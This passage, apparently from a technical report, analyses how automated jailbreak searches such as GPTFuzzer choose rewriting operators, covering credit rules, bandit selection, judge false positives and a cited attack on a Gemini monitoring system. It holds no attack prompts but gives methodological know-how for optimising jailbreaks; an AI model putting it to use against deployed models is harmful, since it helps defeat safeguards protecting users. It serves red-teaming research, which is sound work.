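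They then ran each chosen operator repeatedly for a fixed time, one millisecond in this program, before choosing the next. This gave slow and fast operators equal shares of the computing time. Finally, they replaced each disruptive operator with several versions that altered different fractions of the solution, from 5% to 50%, with more versions at the smaller fractions.

They applied the same kinds of change to two other programs, which both restart regularly from the best solution found so far. One chooses operators at random, while the other adds Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each choice from experience. The table shows both programs' points on the 2011 benchmark, scored against the original contestants.

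| Operators | Simplest random program | Random choice with restarts | Learned choice with restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As supplied | 1 | 69 | 105 |
| With new acceptance rule | 94 | 136 | 149 |
| With repetition as well | 115 | 154 | 164 |
| With varied intensity as well | 154 | 145 | 192 |

The last two columns show the effect of learning most clearly, because the programs differ mainly in how they choose operators. Learning added 36 points with the original operators. Its advantage fell to 13 and then 10 as the operators improved, then rose to 47 once the list included copies of operators at different intensities. It may have risen because the longer list contained more unsuitable options for the learner to avoid. For the simplest program, the new acceptance rule alone added 93 points.

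The simplest program scored 154 points, which would have placed it second in the 2011 contest, but the best programs that learn scored much higher. The simplified version of the contest winner rose from 210 to 225 points when given operators of varied intensity, and TSILS, which learns with a bandit method called Thompson sampling, rose from 220 to 224.

The order changed on three practical problems: freight pickup and delivery, the design of work shifts, and bus driver scheduling. Sobotka and colleagues kept their benchmark settings except for the repetition time, which they lengthened to 10 milliseconds. The simplest random program scored 446 points and found 11 new best-known solutions, although it had struggled to find any valid solution with the original operators.

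Its lead over the learned programs was less clear than the score suggests. FS-ILS, the best of them in its original form, scored 445, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. With varied intensities, TSILS scored 449, the simplified contest winner 422 and the Q-learning program 391. Of these three, only the Q-learning program was significantly worse than random choice. It still scored higher than its random counterpart with restarts, which got 356. So learning helped within that design, but a different design without learning did better than both versions.

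Random choice may have looked weaker on the contest benchmark because researchers had spent years developing programs on it. Adriaensen and colleagues report that the designers of FS-ILS used the 30 contest instances while developing it, and Sobotka and colleagues note that TSILS reuses key parts of FS-ILS. On the new knapsack problem, FS-ILS had an average score of 0.39, against 0.15 for the random program that accepts everything (lower is better). Similarly, a learned rule that a red team tunes on one model could do worse than random choice on another.

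Varied intensity is the easiest of the three changes to copy in a prompt search. A language model can make a light or a heavy rewrite for about the same price, so one operator can be split into three versions that differ in intensity. But the search needs separate trials of each version to learn which is best.

The acceptance rule is harder to copy because it needs a score on which a candidate can be slightly worse than the best, such as a success count over many test questions. Repetition probably transfers least, because route planners can apply an operator many times within milliseconds, while each repetition in a prompt search requires a call to the rewriting model and usually queries to the target.

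### Why fuzzing gains do not carry over directly

A software fuzzer resembles a prompt search more closely than a route planner does. The fuzzer AFL runs the same kind of loop on input files that GPTFuzzer runs on prompts, and keeps a new file if it makes the program under test execute code that earlier files did not reach. In its havoc stage, AFL applies a random series of mutations, such as flipping bits or deleting blocks. Learned schedulers such as MOPT instead choose each mutation with a probability based on its recent results.

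The percentage gain from such a scheduler in fuzzing is a poor guide to the gain in red-teaming, mainly because fuzzers run far more trials. At 1,000 executions per second, a fuzzer runs 86 million trials a day, enough to compare mutations that succeed only once in 100,000 tries. It also gets finer feedback, because reaching new code counts as progress even before anything crashes. A red-teaming search with 4,000 queries and a yes-or-no judge has far fewer trials and coarser feedback.

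Other differences make learned selection more promising for prompts than for fuzzing. A fuzzer's trials are so short that choosing a mutation noticeably reduces the time left for testing. A fair comparison therefore gives the learned and random versions equal time, even if the learned one completes fewer trials. In a prompt search, choosing an operator takes microseconds and the target's answer takes seconds, so the only real drawback of learning is the tries it uses on poor operators. When a fuzzer stacks mutations, it is also hard to tell which one produced the result. A red team can avoid this problem by applying one operator at a time.

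### Operators that are prompts

The closest match to red-teaming, though its purpose is different, is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Prompting strategies for mutation and crossover operators in LLM based evolutionary algorithms* (Simonides, 2026). Simonides studied LLaMEA, a system in which a language model writes optimisation algorithms and improves them over many generations. Its operators are instructions to the model, for example to simplify an algorithm or combine two. As in red-teaming, each result is unpredictable and takes substantial resources to evaluate.

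The thesis compared uniform random choice among ten operators with seven informed strategies. Four used UCB, a bandit rule that favours operators with high average rewards but adds a bonus for those used less often. One of the four used data from the whole run, and the others used data from only the last 120, 60 or 30 operator uses. The other three strategies used a ranking of the operators that Simonides had measured beforehand. Each strategy had six runs of 400 evaluations. The table shows the score of the best algorithm found, where higher is better.

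| Strategy | Mean | Worst run | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random choice | 0.830 | 0.809 | 0.849 |
| UCB, whole run | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| UCB, last 120 uses | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.837 |
| UCB, last 60 uses | 0.840 | 0.816 | 0.874 |
| UCB, last 30 uses | 0.842 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Ranking, top three only | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.867 |
| Ranking, strong preference | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
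| Ranking, mild preference | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.860 |

Five of the seven informed strategies had a higher mean than random choice, but six runs are too few to show that any of them is better. A standard t-test on the individual runs gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the mild ranking and 0.34 for UCB with full memory. If the means and spreads in the table are typical, detecting the first difference with 80% power would take about 16 runs of each version, and detecting the second would take about 50.

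Another reason for caution is that UCB with the shortest memory chose almost uniformly in the later stages, yet its mean was close to that of UCB with full memory. Either its early choices mattered a lot or much of the difference is chance. UCB with full memory produced the best and the worst of all 48 runs. That variability might be acceptable to a team that can run several searches and needs only one excellent result, but probably not to a team that can run only one.

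The operators differed a lot in how often they produced a new best solution. Over all runs, one that combines and simplifies two algorithms did so in 3.6% of its uses, while one meant to produce something different from two given algorithms did so in 0.4%. The ten operators averaged about 1.5%, so always using the best one could have produced at most 2.4 times as many new best solutions. This possible gain is much larger than the 23% saving in Lissovoi and colleagues' analysis of LeadingOnes.

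The searches were too short to estimate this difference from new best solutions. With 400 evaluations and ten operators, random choice tries each operator about 40 times, so the best operator, at a rate of 3.6%, produces one or two new best solutions. A whole search produced about six on average. UCB had somewhat more to learn from, because it also received a reward when an algorithm improved on its parent without becoming the new best.

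The possible gain of 2.4 times is also optimistic, because the operators depend on one another. Simonides first tested each operator separately on stored algorithms, and the instruction to simplify one algorithm performed best overall. But in full searches, that instruction produced new best solutions less often than a general request for improvement. Simonides suggests that repeated simplification leaves less to simplify until other operators add new material. Prompt operators that shorten and expand could easily interact in the same way, in which case a mixture would beat the best single operator.

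This makes a ranking measured in advance less reliable, and the thesis has some evidence on how heavily to rely on it. The strong preference gave the top-ranked operator half of all uses and did no better than random choice. The mild preference gave it about a quarter and had the highest mean in the experiment, even though the ranking was measured with different language models from the one used in the full searches.

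Measuring the ranking required roughly 300 uses of each operator, or at least 3,000 evaluations, which is more than seven full searches use. For a single test of one target, that would be more evaluations than the ranking could save. A team that tests every new version of a model could reuse the ranking, preferably favouring the higher-ranked operators only mildly. The lowest-ranked of ten operators would then still get about 2% of the uses, or nine tries in a search of this length, so the team would have some chance of noticing if that operator had started to work.

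## Deciding what an operator is rewarded for

Assigning credit involves deciding what to measure, which operators to credit, how to combine several measurements, and when to update the credit. This breakdown comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Mutation Operator Selection in Automated Program Repair* (2023), a study of learned operator choice in a program that fixes software bugs.

The simplest thing to measure is the score of the new candidate, such as the number of test questions on which a new template succeeds. But this gives the operator credit for the template it started from. An operator that turned a template with 50 successes into one with 48 would earn more than an operator that turned 5 successes into 15. According to Sharma and colleagues, most published methods use the gain over the parent, and count a loss as zero:

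d = max(0, score of the new candidate − score of its parent).

Other methods compare the new candidate with the best one so far or with the median of the population. Few candidates in a prompt search would beat the best one so far, so operators would rarely earn credit.

The table lists the main ways to turn these measurements into credit. W is the number of recent uses that the rule covers, and d₁ to d_W are the gains from those uses.

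| Rule | Credit | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain | (d₁ + … + d_W) / W | Frequent gains, even small ones |
| Largest gain | max(d₁, …, d_W) | Rare large gains |
| Rank | Share of comparisons with other operators' results that the operator wins | Operators that usually do better, by any margin |
| Quality and diversity | D cos θ + Q sin θ | A chosen mix of better and more varied candidates |
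| Ancestry | Sum of 0.5^x over successful descendants x steps later | Operators whose results lead to later successes |
| Gain per query | Total gain / total queries | Cheap operators |

### Frequent small gains and rare large ones

How the search uses its candidates determines whether average or largest gain is the better measure. Suppose operator A adds one success to a template in half of its uses, and operator B adds 20 successes in 2% of its uses. A's average gain is 0.5, and B's is 0.4.

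If the search builds on every improvement, 50 uses of A add about 25 successes and 50 uses of B add about 20, so ranking them by their averages is correct. But if the search makes 50 variants of the same template and keeps only the best, A adds one success, while B has a 64% chance of adding 20, or about 13 on average.

In *Extreme Value Based Adaptive Operator Selection*, Fialho, Da Costa and colleagues (2008) proposed crediting each operator with its largest recent gain. They argued that an operator like B would probably average zero gain after a few trials, so the search would stop using it. In the example, B has an 82% chance of producing no gain in its first ten uses.

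The idea was tested on OneMax, where a string's score is the number of ones it contains. The string had 10,000 bits, and the search started from all zeros. Each generation, the search made several candidates from the current string and kept the best. One operator flipped exactly one bit, while the other flipped each bit with a probability of 1 in 10,000. At the start, both operators gain one bit on average, but the second sometimes gains none and sometimes gains several.

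With one candidate per generation, the second operator was better only until the string had seven ones, but with 50 candidates it stayed better until the string had 8,722 ones. At the start, the best of 50 candidates from the second operator gains almost four bits, while the one-bit operator can never gain more than one.

Whether learning beat random choice depended on the credit rule. With 50 candidates per generation and a memory of 50 uses, learned choice needed an average of 6,619 generations over 11 runs, against 7,329 for a uniform mixture of the two operators. With a memory of only the latest use, it needed 7,882. With one candidate per generation, learned choice did no better than the one-bit operator alone. Fialho and colleagues had tuned the selection rules beforehand, which is rarely practical for a red team.

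If the memory is too long, an operator keeps its credit after it has stopped working, and if it is too short, the rule discards the rare successes or never records one. Operator B has an 18% chance of showing a large gain in a window of 10 uses and a 64% chance in a window of 50. But GPTFuzzer uses each operator about 100 times, which would fill only two windows of 50.

Crediting the largest gain also rewards luck. Suppose every template from an operator has a true success rate of 10%, and the search scores each one on 20 questions. The average template would succeed on two questions, but the best of 50 would usually succeed on five or six. The operator could therefore earn credit for a success rate of 25% or 30%, even though none of its templates is that good. Testing a record-breaking template on new questions before awarding credit removes most of this error.

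Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Use of Statistical Outlier Detection Method in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, used a more gradual rule. It weights each result by how surprising it is, given how often the search has used the operator:

weight = (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here p is the chance that a single result from any operator would be at least this good, and n is the number of times the search has used this operator. After ten uses, an average result gets a weight of almost zero, a result one standard deviation above the mean gets 0.18, and a result three standard deviations above gets 0.99. The operator's credit is the sum of these weights. In tests with ten operators on ten numerical problems, this rule did considerably better than average credit and clearly beat a search that didn't adapt.

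Neither rule works with a yes-or-no reward. The largest possible gain is then 1, and an operator that succeeds on 10% of its tries has a 99.5% chance of reaching it within 50 uses. An operator with a 20% success rate is practically certain to reach it, so both get the same credit. For a yes-or-no reward, a builder should use the average, which is the success rate.

### Ranks, diversity and cost

Gains tend to shrink as a search progresses, because good candidates are harder to improve. An average that includes early gains can therefore favour operators used early. *Toward Comparison-based Adaptive Operator Selection* addresses this by ranking recent results and ignoring the size of the gains.

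*The Road to VEGAS* (Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues, 2011) explains the version based on the area under a curve. Suppose the last six results, from largest gain to smallest, came from operators A, B, A, A, B and B. A's score is the area under a path that starts at zero and follows this list, moving one step up for each result from A and one step to the right for each result from B. The area is 7 out of a possible 9, which means that A has the larger gain in 7 of the 9 possible pairs of one result from A and one from B. B scores the other 2.

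These rank-based scores would stay the same if every gain were multiplied by ten. This is useful when a judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 10, since the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. But a gain far above the next-highest one counts no more than a gain slightly above it, so an operator with one breakthrough in 50 uses gets little credit. Published versions can partly correct this by giving the top ranks extra weight.

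The rules so far consider only quality. Compass, which di Tollo, Lardeux and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Adaptive Control for Evolutionary Algorithms*, used to control an evolutionary search, also measures how an operator changes the diversity of the population. Its credit is

D cos θ + Q sin θ,

where D is the recent change in diversity and Q the recent change in average quality. The builder chooses the angle θ. At 0° only diversity counts, and at 90° only quality does.

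Suppose one operator has D = 0.1 and Q = 0.5, and another has D = 0.5 and Q = 0.2. At 45° the second earns more (0.49 against 0.42), while at 70° the first does (0.50 against 0.36). The order changes at about 53°, and the method gives the builder no way to decide which side of that angle to choose. The result also depends on the units, so both changes need a common scale. This approach is attractive for a red team because an operator that only produces variations on a known success would add little to D.

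Credit should also account for the number of queries each operator uses, if that number differs. An operator that writes a single message and succeeds 12% of the time yields 12 successes per 100 queries, while one that needs a five-turn conversation and succeeds 30% of the time yields only 6. Dividing by the number of queries can mislead, though, if the target model fails on some questions only in a conversation. The builder can then reserve part of the query budget for the multi-turn operator.

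An operator's success rate should be its total successes divided by its total queries. Suppose an operator produces two templates. The search abandons one after 20 queries without a success, then spends 200 queries on the other and gets 60 successes. The operator has 60 successes in 220 queries, or 27%. Averaging the two templates' rates would give 15%, because the abandoned template would count as much as the one that used ten times as many queries.

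### Yes-or-no and graded rewards

A yes-or-no reward is sparse when the target resists most attacks. At a 2% success rate, a search gets about 49 zeros for every success, and a prompt that nearly worked scores the same zero as a hopeless one. A graded reward gives some information on every try, but it may measure something other than success.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. They trained a small neural network with reinforcement learning to choose among GPTFuzzer's five operators, and a small language model did the rewriting. They tested this setup with 20 harmful requests on four open models, each with between one and four billion parameters.

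An attack succeeded if the target's answer contained no refusal phrase and was similar enough to a reference answer from a model without safety training. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between vectors representing the two answers, and it had to reach 0.7. The yes-or-no reward depended on passing this threshold, while the graded reward used the similarity itself. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

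| Target | Unmodified questions | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The graded reward did better on the two Llama models and worse on Qwen and Tiny-aya. The losses are more certain than the gains, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two rewards are well apart on Qwen and Tiny-aya but overlap on the Llama models, widely on the smaller one and slightly on the larger. The graded reward gave more consistent results across runs on all four models.

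Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no reward did worse on the Llama models because those models refuse more often, which leaves the search with almost nothing to learn from. A further experiment supports this. When the researchers added filters that blocked harmful prompts and answers, successes became rarer, and the graded reward did better with every combination of target and filter.

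They also suggest that the graded reward can hinder a search on easier targets if similarity is a poor measure of success. Similarity and success were only loosely connected for the smaller Llama model, where average similarity rose only from 0.58 for unmodified questions to 0.63 with the graded reward, while the success rate more than doubled.

The reward definitions make the comparison harder to interpret. The main text defines the graded reward as the average similarity over all questions, but an appendix defines it as the highest similarity on any question, divided by the maximum number of steps. The appendix version would reward an operator for getting close on one question, even if it did badly on the other 19. The appendix also defines the yes-or-no reward as the share of questions that pass, which is nearly the same as the success rate in the table. If the code followed the appendix,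 only the search using the yes-or-no reward was directly optimising the reported result.

Similarity to a reference answer is also a questionable test of harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that some reference answers may be refusals, which would inflate the success rates. The one success they document is an answer about teaching children to use firearms, which had a similarity of 0.93. It recommends checking local laws, storing guns safely and finding a qualified instructor, so many judges would call it harmless.

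The experiment compares two rewards. Adding a bonus for reaching a similarity threshold made no measurable difference on three of the targets and slightly worsened results on Qwen. The experiment does not show that learning helped, because the baseline was the unmodified questions rather than random choice among the operators.

For most prompt searches, the safest graded reward is probably the number of test questions on which a template succeeds, because it distinguishes between templates and still counts actual successes. A less direct measure, such as similarity, seems worth the risk only when the target refuses everything and the count is therefore always zero.

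### Credit for the judge's mistakes

Judge errors do more damage when their rates differ between operators. Suppose operator A truly succeeds on 8% of its attempts and its failures are flat refusals, 1% of which the judge wrongly flags as successes. Operator B succeeds on 5% of its attempts, and its failures are long, cooperative but harmless answers, 15% of which the judge wrongly flags. The judge recognises 90% of both operators' real successes.

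| | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 8% | 5% |
| Real successes that the judge flags | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 0.9% | 14.3% |
| Success rate that the search records | 8.1% | 18.8% |

A learned rule would soon give B most of the budget. Over 1,000 tries, B would produce about 50 real successes, while choosing randomly between A and B would produce about 65. The learned search would therefore report more successes than random choice but find fewer real ones.

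Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can be compared only if they validly measure the same thing, and a judge can have different error rates for different attack methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that such differences can change how attacks rank. A learned search is especially vulnerable to this problem because it acts on the false ranking thousands of times.

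Crude judges make very large errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that judges which only look for certain words flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers from modern models. The share of flagged answers that are real successes is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ),

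where π is the true success rate, η the share of real successes that the judge flags, and φ the share of harmless answers that it flags. With a true success rate of 5%, only 14% of the flagged answers would be real. At 1%, only 3% would be.

Language models used as judges are also unreliable on the answers that earn an operator credit, which are those a judge has flagged. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four such models with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy on all answers is surely higher, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals.

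They also found that false positives accounted for much of the apparent success of some attacks, including best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a question. The same can happen with operators. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an operator that makes ten variations per use, and gets credit if any of them is flagged, has an almost 10% chance of a false success.

The best remedy is to check successes before awarding credit. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a fast judge to guide the search, then showed every apparent success to five models from different companies. It counted a success only if at least four confirmed it. An earlier panel of three worked poorly because one member confirmed nearly everything.

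However, that panel voted after the attack had ended, so it corrected the reported success rate, but the search had still relied on the fast judge. To correct the credit given to operators, the panel has to vote before the search updates its scores. This takes more time and more calls to the judges, but no extra queries to the target, and the panel only needs to check the flagged answers.

A team can also have people label some of the flagged answers from each operator, then multiply the operator's recorded success rate by the share that are real successes. In the example, this gives 7.2% for A and 4.5% for B, which puts them in the right order. Collecting enough answers to label is slow when an operator rarely produces flagged ones, and A would need about 600 tries to produce 50.

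An operator can also earn false credit by changing what the prompt asks for. A rewrite that turns a harmful request into a harmless one will get a helpful answer, and a judge that gives too little weight to the original request may count that answer as a success. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested attacks on a monitoring system, guarded against this by counting an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer to the rewritten prompt was at least as harmful as a model's answer to the original request.

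### Questions that get harder during the search

A search meant to break as many questions as possible may remove each question once a template succeeds on it. This saves queries, but it leaves questions that are harder on average, so operators used later receive less reward.

Suppose a test set has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Every operator breaks 40% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones. The search uses five operators in turn and removes the questions each one breaks. The table gives expected values.

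| Use | Easy questions left | Hard questions left | Questions broken | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 100 | 45 | 22.5% |
| Second | 60 | 95 | 28.8 | 18.5% |
| Third | 36 | 90.3 | 18.9 | 15.0% |
| Fourth | 21.6 | 85.7 | 12.9 | 12.0% |
| Fifth | 13.0 | 81.5 | 9.3 | 9.8% |

The first operator appears more than twice as good as the fifth, although all five are equally good. Comparing the number of broken questions instead of success rates widens the gap to almost fivefold. A learned rule would then prefer the first operator, and correcting the mistake might take many more uses.

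One remedy is to compare operators on the same questions. The search can test all five on the full set and remove the broken questions only at the end of the round. In the example, this takes 1,000 queries instead of 683 and breaks the same 115 questions on average. Another version uses fewer queries by keeping a small fixed set of questions for scoring and never removing them, although 20 questions give only a rough score.

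The other remedy is to subtract the success rate that an average operator would have on the remaining questions:

credit = observed success rate − expected success rate.

In the example, all five operators then get zero. An operator that broke 14% of the questions in fifth place would get 4.2 points and correctly rank above one that broke 22.5% in first place.

The expected rate is hard to estimate. No attempt on any remaining question has succeeded so far, so an estimate based only on those attempts would be zero. A builder can instead estimate the rate from earlier searches on a similar target, or from the average result of other operators at about the same stage. The second method needs no earlier data, but it works only if the search keeps using several operators.

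### Crediting one operator in a chain

A successful prompt often results from several operators applied in a row. Suppose a template succeeds on 10 questions. The search expands it, which lowers the count to 4, then rephrases it, which raises the count to 6, and then shortens it, which raises the count to 35. If each operator is rewarded for its improvement over the parent prompt, *expand* gets nothing, *rephrase* gets 2 and *shorten* gets 29. Yet *shorten* may have worked only because the earlier steps had added something useful.

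Most methods credit only the last operator. In *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006) tested passing a share of the credit back to a candidate's ancestors, as Davis had also done. The share halved at each step for six steps, so the most distant ancestor got less than 2%. When a candidate had two parents, only the parent more similar to it received credit.

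This method has a problem called hitchhiking. If one candidate is a breakthrough, all its ancestors also gain many successful descendants, whether or not they contributed anything. A candidate therefore received no credit if all its successful descendants came through a single child.

On ten numerical problems, passing credit back improved the search more than either of the other two design choices tested, and it worked best when combined with the rule for outliers. This is interesting for prompt search because the basic measurement was only whether a candidate survived, and counting its surviving descendants turned that yes-or-no result into a graded one.

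Sharma and colleagues, however, left ancestry out of their framework because earlier work suggested that using it sometimes makes results worse. The rule against hitchhiking also requires an ancestor to have successful descendants through at least two children, and few templates will meet that condition in a search that tests only a few hundred.

Before choosing a rule for sharing credit, a builder should find out whether chains help. In the tests on Gemini's monitoring system, several adaptive steps did no better than repeating the first step. A long chain there was just a series of separate attempts, so its earlier steps deserved no credit. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that the effect varied by target. Chains of up to 50 steps helped on the Llama models, while five steps worked best on Qwen and length hardly mattered on Tiny-aya. A builder can check this by comparing chains with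 single steps, using the same number of queries for each.

If chains do help, the most direct way to divide the credit among their steps is to repeat a successful chain with one step missing. If the final template works just as well without *expand*, *expand* should get none of the credit. Because the rewriting is partly random, each shortened chain has to be run several times. For a three-step chain, five runs of each shortened version produce 15 new templates, or 1,500 queries if each template is tested on 100 questions, so this makes sense only for the most valuable successes.

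A builder can also treat a pair of operators as a single operator and credit it separately. Five operators form 25 ordered pairs, so a budget of 4,000 single-query tries would allow 160 tries of each pair. That is fewer than the roughly 200 needed to tell a 20% success rate from a 10% one. Adding only the two most promising pairs to the original five operators would allow more than 500 tries of each of the seven.

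## Choosing the rule that picks the next operator

The five operators from the budget estimate are enough to compare the main selection rules. One succeeds on 20% of its tries and the other four on 10%, so random choice succeeds 12% of the time. A good rule quickly raises that rate towards 20%, but also detects if a different operator becomes the best.

In the formulas below, K is the number of operators, qᵢ the score of operator i, nᵢ the number of times the search has used it, and N the total number of uses.

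### Probability matching

Probability matching uses each operator in proportion to its score. According to DaCosta and colleagues, it was by far the most popular rule when they wrote in 2008. After each use, it updates the score of the operator it used:

new qᵢ = qᵢ + α × (reward − qᵢ).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how fast old results lose their influence. The rule then sets every operator's probability:

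Pᵢ = Pmin + (1 − K × Pmin) × qᵢ / (q₁ + … + q_K).

Pmin is a floor that keeps every operator in use, in case a poor one improves.

In the example, even with exact scores and no floor, the best operator gets only 20/60, or a third, of the tries. The search then succeeds 13.3% of the time, hardly better than random choice. A 5% floor lowers this to 13.0%. *An Adaptive Pursuit Strategy for Allocating Operator Probabilities* (Thierens) gives a starker case, in which one operator always earns 10 and the other always earns 9. With a 10% floor, probability matching ends up choosing the better operator 52% of the time and the worse one 48%.

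The problem grows with the number of operators. Shao, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Automated Operator Portfolio for Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* that the rule works poorly when there are a few good operators among many mediocre ones. If nineteen operators had a 10% success rate and one had a 20% success rate, the best operator would get under 10% of the tries.

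Judge errors also make the selection probabilities more equal. If the judge counts 10% of failures as successes, the recorded success rates become 28% and 19%, and the best operator's selection probability in the five-operator example falls from 33% to 27%.

The learning rate α needs careful choice when rewards are yes or no. An operator's score is about as noisy as a plain average over its last (2 − α)/α uses. At α = 0.8 that is 1.5 uses, so the scores in the log jump after every result. At α = 0.01 it is 199 uses, close to the 200 needed to tell a 20% success rate from a 10% one.

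With a low α, however, the starting score takes a long time to fade. Thierens starts every score at 1. With α = 0.01, an operator that succeeds 10% of the time would need about 290 uses for its score to fall to 0.15. If the scores in the log are still drifting down from their starting value when the budget runs out, the search has learned very little. To avoid this, di Tollo and colleagues mention letting α shrink as 1/(t + 1), where t counts the updates so far, which makes the score a plain average. A builder can start this way and fix α once it has fallen to the desired value.

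### Adaptive pursuit and the cost of a floor

Thierens's alternative, adaptive pursuit, updates the scores in the same way but gives most of the tries to the current leader. After each use, it finds the operator with the highest score and moves the probabilities:

- leader: new P = P + β × (Pmax − P)
- all others: new P = P + β × (Pmin − P)

Here Pmax = 1 − (K − 1) × Pmin, and β sets how fast the probabilities change. With a 5% floor, the best of the five operators eventually gets 80% of the tries, and the search succeeds 18% of the time. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a judge error that raises all of them without changing their order doesn't affect the selection.

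Thierens compared adaptive pursuit and probability matching in a simulation with five operators whose average rewards ranged from 1 to 5. Every 200 steps, the simulation reassigned the rewards to the operators at random. Each operator always had at least a 10% chance of being chosen, so the best operator could get at most 60% of the tries. Adaptive pursuit gave it about 56% with good settings, while probability matching gave it about 26%. The average reward was about 3.9 for adaptive pursuit and 3.3 for probability matching, compared with 3 for random choice and 5 for always choosing the best operator.

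With α at 0.1, adaptive pursuit used the best operator only 40% to 43% of the time, because its scores adjusted too slowly after each change. This result doesn't justify a high α for red-teaming, because the simulation's rewards were much less noisy than yes-or-no results from operators with success rates of 10% and 20%. Each simulated reward was within 1 of the operator's average, so a few uses were enough to show which operator was better.

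A simpler rule, ε-greedy, uses the operator with the highest estimated reward with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all K operators. It is the same as adaptive pursuit with β = 1 and a minimum probability of ε/K for each operator. With ε = 0.2, the best of the five operators would get 84% of the tries, and the search would succeed 18.4% of the time.

These figures assume that the rule has found the best operator. If the best operator has an unlucky start and its selection probability drops to a 5% floor, the search needs about 1,000 more tries to use it another 50 times. It is therefore a warning sign if the log shows that one operator took the lead in the first few dozen tries and never lost it. Trying every operator equally often at the start reduces the risk. A leader that changes every few uses usually means α is too high.

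As operators are added, the minimum selection probability for each one diverts more attempts from the best operator. The table assumes that one operator succeeds 20% of the time, that all the others succeed 10% of the time, and that the rule has already found the best one.

| Operators | Best operator's share, 5% floor | Success rate, 5% floor | Best operator's share, 1% floor | Success rate, 1% floor | Success rate, random choice |
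| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 18.0% | 96% | 19.6% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 55% | 15.5% | 91% | 19.1% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 30% | 13.0% | 86% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 10.5% | 81% | 18.1% | 10.5% |

With 20 operators, a 5% floor on each one's selection probability makes the choice uniformly random. A 1% floor avoids this, but over 4,000 tries it gives each neglected operator only 40 tries and about four successes, too few to notice a modest improvement. It is probably better to reserve a fixed share of the budget, such as 20%, for the operators that aren't leading and divide it among them. If that leaves too few tries for each, the list of operators is too long for the budget.

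### Upper-confidence-bound bandits

UCB (upper confidence bound), the rule that Simonides tested, has no floor. It picks the operator with the highest total of average reward and bonus:

qᵢ + √(c × ln N / nᵢ).

The bonus shrinks as the search uses an operator and slowly grows while the operator goes unused, so the search eventually tries every operator again. The standard version, UCB1, sets c to 2. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that success rates stay fixed. Under those assumptions, the reward it loses compared with always using the best operator grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries.

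That guarantee concerns long runs, and UCB1 performs poorly at the budgets of a prompt search. Its allocation can be estimated by finding how many uses of each operator would make all five totals equal. By this estimate, the best operator gets about 36% of the first 1,000 tries, for an overall success rate of 13.6%. Over 4,000 tries it gets 53%, for a rate of 15.3% and about 613 successes. The crude learner that tried each operator 50 times and then committed to one got 703.

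UCB1 explores this much because its bonus has to be large enough for any rewards between 0 and 1. For an operator that succeeds 20% of the time, the bonus is about ten times the standard error of its average. Lowering c to 0.2 cuts the bonus to about three standard errors and raises the best operator's share of 4,000 tries to almost 90%, unless early bad luck causes the rule to favor a worse operator. DaCosta and colleagues also advise limiting exploration when there are many options or the run is short.

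Other versions replace c with the observed variance of the operator's rewards. These need a minimum variance. An operator that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all of its first ten tries. Its average reward and variance would then both be zero, so it would get no bonus and the search might never use it again.

When c is too high, the log has nearly equal use counts for the operators even though their scores clearly differ. When c is too low, the rule starts picking one operator almost every time within a few dozen tries. This also happens if the builder forgets to rescale the reward. If a template's reward is its number of successes on 100 questions, typical scores are 10 and 20, and a bonus of 0.26 is too small to affect the choice.

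UCB can also work poorly when a search sends many prompts at once, because it picks the same operator until a new result arrives. A batch of 20 prompts would all use one operator. *Operator Selection using Improved Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandit* similarly cautions that updating after every application can create positive feedback and hinder parallel evaluation. Rules that draw operators at random spread a batch across operators without special handling.

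Di Tollo and colleagues point out that adding an operator midway also causes trouble, because UCB has to use the new operator many times before its count catches up. In the example, a sixth operator with a 10% success rate, added after 4,000 tries, would get about 470 uses almost in a row. They describe a variation that bases the bonus on how long an operator has gone unused.

### Bandits that start again after a change

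A plain average adapts slowly. Suppose the best operator has succeeded on 20% of 800 tries and its success rate then drops to 5%. Its average would take another 1,600 tries to fall to 10%. UCB's bonus would lead the search to try other operators sooner, but it would still waste many tries.

DaCosta and colleagues dealt with this by combining UCB1 with the Page-Hinkley test, which detects changes in a series of results. For each operator, the test keeps a running sum m and adds the following amount after every use:

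reward − average reward so far + δ.

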